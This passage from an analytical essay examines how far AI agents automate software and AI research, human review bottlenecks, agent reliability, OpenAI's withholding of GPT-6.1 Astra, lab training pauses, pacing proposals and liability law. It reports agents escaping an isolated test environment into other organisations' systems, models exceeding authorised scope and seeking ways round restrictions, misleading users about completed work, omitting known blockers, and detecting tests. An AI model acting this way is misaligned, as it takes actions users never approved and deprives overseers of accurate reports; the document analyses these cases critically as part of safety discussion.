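He and colleagues counted pull requests, which must go through further steps before they become part of a product that people use. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and tracked their work through to release. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer in the same week a year earlier. Programmers from the same year would have made a less reliable comparison, because many of them were probably using AI privately.

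Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. People who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

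The paper's explanation is that AI-written code and human work are poor substitutes for each other. Amdahl's law makes a similar point about time. Here the measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *A* and people put the same effort into the next stage, the output of that stage grows by a factor of

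[θ × *A*^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which output would rise at first if the amount of code rose by 1 per cent. Suppose θ is 0.5, a number chosen only for illustration. Then 1.5 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 16 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. An unlimited amount of code would also raise it by 26 per cent, because by then everything depends on the people.

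A gain early in the process shrinks at each later stage. A modest improvement in reviewing or releasing software can therefore be worth more than a much larger improvement in writing it. Companies that already have plenty of AI-written code have a strong reason to automate the human stages next, which He and colleagues saw happening with review.

But customers may be part of the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the additional apps are poor or customers take time to find them, and the data don't show which. If demand is the limit, a company would gain little by removing its reviewers.

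The estimates also come from programmers who chose to adopt AI, perhaps just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by matching programmers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. Their data omit most software that companies write for their own use.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build AI have the strongest reasons to remove delays, because the sooner they have a better model, the sooner they can use it to develop the next one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and human review has become the slowest step there too.

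Research also involves choosing what to try and working out what the results mean. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the trend is probably more informative than the exact share.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a different measure, the amount of agent time the company's research staff used. By mid-August they were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own, up from less than one before June. It also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which the company means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

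If a workday is eight hours, that is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. This measures how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. Many researchers run several agents at once, so the figure doesn't mean that each person manages a single assistant. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what to do while agents take on bounded pieces of the work.

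In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks, and OpenAI used another AI agent to judge which tasks succeeded. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, which greatly affects how much time the agents save.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text its agents wrote. That fits Drexler's expectation that people will keep making strategic decisions, but the share of text is weak evidence, because a plan for a month of work may take only a page.

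### Two research questions

The companies produced these figures themselves, so independent tests are valuable. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI, and additional computing for experiments, and had it write its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

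The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming and ran all the experiments without help. Both papers were still clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. They left more than half of their AI budget unspent and broke explicit instructions about paper length.

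Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to other AI systems for review. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human researchers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and no person was there to tell them to start again.

This is the main contrast with Bun. Both projects ran for days on recent Claude models, with separate copies checking the work. Sumner had a test suite that defined success, and he stepped in when a workflow went wrong. Kirgis's agents had neither advantage and ran on an older model, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

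Two papers are a small sample, and graders may be harsh when they know that an AI wrote a paper and have already answered the question their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own programming software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better. AI has improved very quickly at research tasks with a definite answer, such as rerunning the code behind a published paper to confirm its results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models went from completing about 20 per cent of the tasks in one such test to completing nearly all of them in fifteen months.

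### Can the process feed itself?

If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating without any increase in human effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this as feedback loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Whether a loop sustains itself depends on the product of its elasticities, which measure how much each step responds to the one before.

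Suppose AI that is 1 per cent better makes research 0.5 per cent faster, and research that is 1 per cent faster makes AI 0.8 per cent better. The product of the two effects is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. An initial 10 per cent improvement in AI then leads to another of 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and the total levels off at around 17 per cent. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last.

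A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also distinguishes AI that improves only at AI research benchmarks from AI that improves at economically useful work in general. The distinction matters here because agents do best where a test can score them.

Human review weakens the feedback loop. If research worked like the software example, with θ at 0.5, a 1 per cent increase in code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.5 per cent. Once the amount of code had doubled, another 1 per cent would raise output by only about 0.11 per cent. Faster programming alone is therefore unlikely to start a runaway process, and a laboratory that wants one also has to automate the judging.

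### Can people guide research from outside?

In section 24 of his report, Drexler claims that people can guide and monitor automated AI research from outside the cycle without slowing it. If he is right, laboratories can keep people in charge without falling far behind competitors. The evidence supports his claim more strongly for setting goals than for judging results.

Setting goals takes little time, no matter how much work the agents do. A few decisions by Sumner about how to translate Bun were enough to direct thousands of small jobs. The agents didn't have to wait for him to approve each job. A slow disk also held them up.

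Judging results is harder because the work grows with the number of results. If agents finish ten projects a day and a person needs two hours to judge each one properly, that is 20 hours of judging a day, whether it happens during the research cycle or after it. The person can judge only a sample or rely on a test, as Sumner largely did. Open-ended research has no such test, and someone skimming ten papers might well miss flaws like the small artificial datasets that undermined both of Kirgis's.

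Agents can start another project while earlier work awaits review, as Drexler may reply, so the backlog doesn't delay them when projects are independent. But when the next experiment depends on whether the last one was sound, they have to either wait or build on work that nobody has judged.

Monitoring AI agents causes almost no delay until something goes wrong. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research systems, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. Monitoring that never delays work may be missing problems.

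People at OpenAI are also currently more involved than Drexler's scheme requires. Someone who has to rescue an agent halfway through a six-hour task is taking part in the work. As agents improve, these rescues should become rarer, and researchers will be able to move outside the cycle, as he predicted. Their main job would then be judging a much larger number of results.

A laboratory could hold back its agents until its staff caught up, but it would risk falling behind a rival that didn't. It would be much easier to keep its reviewers and ask them to read a smaller share of the work, as He's software company did.

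## Reliability in company use, and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Programmers can skip some reviews because tests catch many of the same mistakes. Most other work has no such tests, and companies give agents much less freedom in that work.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom worked on agents that already served real users, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. About 68 per cent of the agents in use took ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in. About 70 per cent ran on an off-the-shelf model that the team had instructed but not trained further, and 74 per cent depended mainly on people to judge the results. Most of the interviewed teams had fixed the order of the steps in advance. These systems use general models, but they are much closer to Drexler's bounded services than to a unified autonomous agent.

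The teams found reliability the hardest problem, and they dealt with it by carefully designing the surrounding system instead of waiting for better models. Speed mattered less than Gwern's argument would suggest. About two-thirds of the working agents could take minutes or longer to respond, because their jobs used to take a person much longer.

Agents have improved a lot since that survey, and more companies now use them. *The state of AI in 2026*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was 37 per cent, about the same as the year before. These are managers' own answers, and they don't measure how much the agents are allowed to do alone.

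Anthropic measured that more directly in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), using its customers' records. Half of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent, having moved from approving steps to monitoring them.

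In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, about 73 per cent of actions seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, but they are consistent with the approval rule.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, removed people faster than that and then changed course. In early 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person if they wanted one. But it kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work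 of 853 staff.

### How long a task can a buyer trust an agent with?

METR, which ran the trial of experienced programmers, measures the length of the tasks that an agent can complete. It gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon refers to the person's time, so an agent might finish a "four-hour" task in twenty minutes.

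On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. The curve has the form

chance of success / chance of failure = (*h* / *t*)^*s*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *s* sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons imply that *s* is about 0.585. With that value we can extend the curve to the success rates that many buyers need:

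| Success rate the buyer needs | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations. They assume that the curve keeps its shape far from the middle, where a few badly written tasks could distort it, so the exact numbers mean little. Even the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a margin of error from under two hours to more than twenty.

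The newest figures are much higher and harder to interpret. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also doesn't regard its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

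The 80 per cent horizon is also growing quickly, doubling every 4.2 months by the UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 estimate. If that rate held for the year after Opus 4.5 came out, the horizon would have grown from 27 minutes to a little over three hours. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which many jobs in a company lack.

Buyers who need a success rate above 50 per cent can split a job into shorter tasks, but this only works if someone checks each piece. If a company splits a job of 4 hours 49 minutes into eleven pieces of about 27 minutes, and each piece succeeds 80 per cent of the time with independent failures, all eleven succeed about 9 per cent of the time. The undivided job succeeds 50 per cent of the time, perhaps because an agent that does the whole job can notice and repair its earlier mistakes.

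If an employee checks each piece and has the agent redo any that fail, the job takes about 14 attempts on average. At five minutes per check, the employee spends about 70 minutes on a job that would otherwise have taken nearly five hours, and nearly every piece ends up right, as far as the employee can tell. That makes the agent worth using, and it explains why a company might buy one and still limit it to ten steps at a time.

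With an 80 per cent horizon of three hours, the company could split the same job into two pieces and check only those. Better models therefore let companies go longer between approvals well before they make approval pointless.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

To do longer tasks, an agent has to keep trying when something goes wrong. But OpenAI has found that while its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, one newer model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction. Customers want an agent to keep trying when a page fails to load, but not when it lacks permission.

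OpenAI met this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 and had designed to handle more complex tasks with less human help (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less inclined to give up early (Digital Trends, *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*). In internal tests, however, it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without checking back, used outside services when that could be risky, and misled users about what it had done.

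Either fault is bad for a customer, and each makes the other worse. If an agent exceeds its instructions without asking, the customer has no chance to approve the action. If the agent then misreports its work, the customer can't easily find the problem afterwards either.

In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty with the next version as a trade-off between respecting its limits and continuing to work when a task gets hard.

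OpenAI announced the decision in the middle of several months of stops and restarts:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Agents in a security test left their isolated environment and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI paused some of its research work. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned runs. |
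| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. |
| 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet when it should not have. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. |
| 28 September | OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol before the month ended. |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumed training its most capable models. |
| 26 October | OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra. |
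| 17 November | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. |

The August pause covered training to prepare models for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

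The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI spent part of it using its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems, which it then repaired. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI says the September incident and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra were separate, so we shouldn't count the pause among the consequences of withholding the model.

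### Did reliability stop the product or delay it?

OpenAI had a more autonomous product almost ready and decided not to sell it, even though it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. This suggests that reliability outweighed autonomy. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A company whose agent exceeded its instructions and then hid it might well have switched to Anthropic.

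But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. It promoted the model for complex professional projects such as building financial models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep work, at a fraction of the cost. The release came days before Anthropic was due to list its shares.

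It is unclear how much OpenAI had fixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises OpenAI's safety results, in which the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. Those results suggest OpenAI had largely repaired the problem with authorised scope. However, when reporting on their work, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses under "Blocker Deception". Misleading users about completed work was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market.

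GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave for a customer. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder.

Reliability determined which version customers got and when, but the episode looks more like a delay than a change of direction, because OpenAI never gave up the aim of an agent that needs less help. It has a strong commercial reason to fix the faults, since customers can leave an agent alone for longer if it asks when it should. It also hopes to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model.

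Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and customers who wanted something newer could buy GPT-6.1 Sol, so OpenAI lost only the extra sales that a better Astra would have brought over seven weeks. If Anthropic had been selling a far better agent and OpenAI had had nothing else to offer, the same faults might not have stopped the release.

OpenAI handled its own training differently, resuming it with internet access blocked. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company calling this the responsible approach given the present state of alignment research and monitoring. The block doesn't depend on the model's judgement about what it may do. OpenAI can't impose it on a customer's agent that needs the internet, for example to book trips. The customer can only limit which sites and accounts the agent reaches,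 as users of ChatGPT agent could.

### What the laboratories say about their rivals

Leaders of these companies describe strong pressure from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was urgent both to raise safety standards and to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

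Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the July incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently as agents and there was little to learn from studying them.

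He proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

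Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but it did not promise to slow down alone. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains that limits on speed need an agreement among competitors, which may also need an antitrust waiver. The difference between the two commitments is useful evidence of the pressure Gwern describes, because Anthropic says it wants a slower pace.

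That article also describes a model of a race between two players, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how large the winner's advantage would be, how much harm losing control would do, and how uncertain it is that the prize exists. In one outcome, both players would prefer to pause, but each fears being the only one to do so. In another, the leader pauses and the other player catches up. The article applies the model to countries, but the laboratories' statements about one another fit the first outcome quite well. Outside evaluators could help there by showing each company whether the other had slowed down.

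Amodei has a stake in how people see this race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition worsens the risks, but points out that Anthropic is winning and was preparing to go public. A limit on everyone's speed would tend to favor whichever company was ahead. Sam Altman said he agreed with Amodei on the need for pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

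In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. OpenAI had been willing to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei also claims, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to build superhuman AI itself.

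Even if the companies agreed to slow down, they would probably still sell autonomous agents eventually. Amodei wants the extra time so developers can make their models safer, and a model that reliably stays within its instructions is also easier to sell for work done without human approval.

### The legal price of acting without approval

The approval rule compares the cost of review with the losses it prevents, but a company counts only the losses it has to bear itself. Liability law changes that. Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans and the software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of applicants. Each mistake costs the bank $20 in lost profit and the applicant $400, and a reviewer who costs $1 per application would catch half of the mistakes. If the bank bears only its own loss, a review saves

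1% × 0.5 × $20 = $0.10

and isn't worth $1. If the bank also has to compensate every wrongly rejected applicant, the review saves

1% × 0.5 × $420 = $2.10

and the bank should keep the reviewer. If only one applicant in ten ever wins compensation, the saving falls to 30 cents, and the bank would drop the review again. So liability protects approval only where people can find out that a system has wronged them and can afford to complain.

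Courts and legislators have so far shown little sympathy for companies that blame their AI systems for harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 in all. The sum is small, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer thousands of times. Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in court, as a defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously.

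The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover death, injury and damage to private property, but not a company's purely financial losses, so a business whose agent buys the wrong stock would usually have to rely on its contract with the agent's supplier.

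The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, how autonomous the system is, and where a company uses it. The Act also requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

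These rules would not cover most of the agents discussed so far, including the one booking the trip to Lisbon. They would apply to the furniture maker's automated executive if it chose which workers to make redundant.

An amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, European companies can use agents for these purposes without meeting Article 14, though other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

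Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk uses, a company such as a bank might comply by having a few trained employees monitor thousands of decisions and intervene when something looks wrong. The law therefore makes it expensive to remove people altogether, but adds much less to the cost of having them monitor decisions instead of approving each one.
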